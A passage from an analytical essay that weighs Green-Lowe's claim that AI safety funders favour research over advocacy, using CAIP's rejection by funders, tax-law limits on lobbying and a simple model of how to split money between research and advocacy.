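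He used websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He thought the ratio should be the other way round, since research helps only if someone takes it to legislators. He argued that a surveyor is useful to a team of 1,000 builders, but a team of two should not spend half its time surveying. He listed eleven "orphaned" proposals that researchers had published and nobody had turned into a bill.

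Experience elsewhere partly supports Green-Lowe, because good evidence often goes unused. The US cities that tested their own letters, for example, dropped most of the changes that worked. But his count leaves out government employees, who also turn research into policy. RAND sent drafts straight to the White House, and researchers helped Anthropic write its safety policy. If officials and company staff count as people who turn research into policy, researchers look less numerous by comparison. Many think tank staff do both jobs, so the ratio depends on how he classified them.

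Even an accurate ratio of researchers to advocates is not enough to decide where the next dollar should go. Suppose the field's results are proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by the number of advocates. An extra advocate then adds 3.6 times as much as an extra researcher, and the best split is equal numbers of each. But if a 1% increase in research improved results four times as much as a 1% increase in advocacy, the best split would be four researchers to one advocate, close to the ratio Green-Lowe found. He needed evidence about the effect of each activity, and the experiments on lobbying are too small, and their results too mixed, to provide it.

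He also blamed the funders. By his count, the grantmaking teams at five large AI safety funders had almost four people with research backgrounds for every one with political advocacy experience. He complained that they rejected CAIP without scores or benchmarks, and urged them to publish written criteria, as many ordinary foundations do.

The funders gave several reasons for turning CAIP down. Open Philanthropy wrote to Green-Lowe that CAIP's counterfactual impact did not clear its "especially high bar" for groups that lobby. It doubted CAIP's political skills and thought its lobbying record, though better than expected, was not strong enough. It added that other advocacy groups were doing great work and that donors could not fund them all. Longview Philanthropy called CAIP's work good but preferred other AI policy projects. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional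 fund used formal criteria.

US tax law also explains part of the gap between research and advocacy. An ordinary charity can do only limited lobbying. Groups that want to lobby more usually register under another section of the tax code. Donations to these groups are not tax-deductible, and many foundations find it difficult to fund them.

Some grantmakers dispute that money was the main constraint. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy said his team had looked for right-of-centre AI policy projects for years and had lacked promising opportunities, not funding. He acknowledged that the foundation's main donor would not fund some work of this kind, but said his team recommended it to others. A commenter on a later forum post, *Stop donating to AI safety research*, listed several large AI policy grants from Open Philanthropy (by then renamed Coefficient Giving)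 that the post had missed. The post's author replied that they had all gone to ordinary charities, not to groups that can lobby freely.

CAIP's own record could support either side. It spent about $2 million over two years, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and persuaded three offices to change draft bills, for example to give a safety office more powers. These changes are better evidence of impact than the number of meetings, but their value depended on whether the bills passed. A former employee concluded that nobody really knew what impact CAIP had, and also described problems that had little to do with any bias against advocacy, such as hiring too fast and disagreements over strategy. A co-founder left within a year.

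Green-Lowe reported that one donor had tried to measure impact by asking how much good CAIP's laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He thought this should have favoured CAIP, because its laws were less likely to pass but would do much more good. Both the donor's question and Green-Lowe's reply leave out how much CAIP raised the laws' chances of passing. If CAIP's law were worth 1,000 units and CAIP raised its chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point, CAIP's work would be worth one unit. A group that added five points to the chance of a law worth 100 units would achieve five units, and CAIP would have to add half a point to its own law's chance to match that. Neither side published an estimate of how much CAIP had changed its laws' chances. Under the written criteria Green-Lowe wanted, like the nine-condition formula for scoring campaigns, the funders would at least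 have had to state one.

CAIP closed in 2025 for lack of money. The former employee guessed that donors were then spending about $20 million a year on direct advocacy for AI safety, or 2.5% of all AI safety funding. Anthropic gave that much to Public First Action in a single gift in February 2026. That gift pays for election campaigns rather than meetings with congressional staff. If lobbying groups receive similar gifts, their hiring will show whether money or talent was the constraint. If they can hire many capable people who were not already working on AI policy, Green-Lowe was probably right that funders had held advocacy back. If they mostly hire from one another at higher salaries, Muehlhauser's explanation is more likely.
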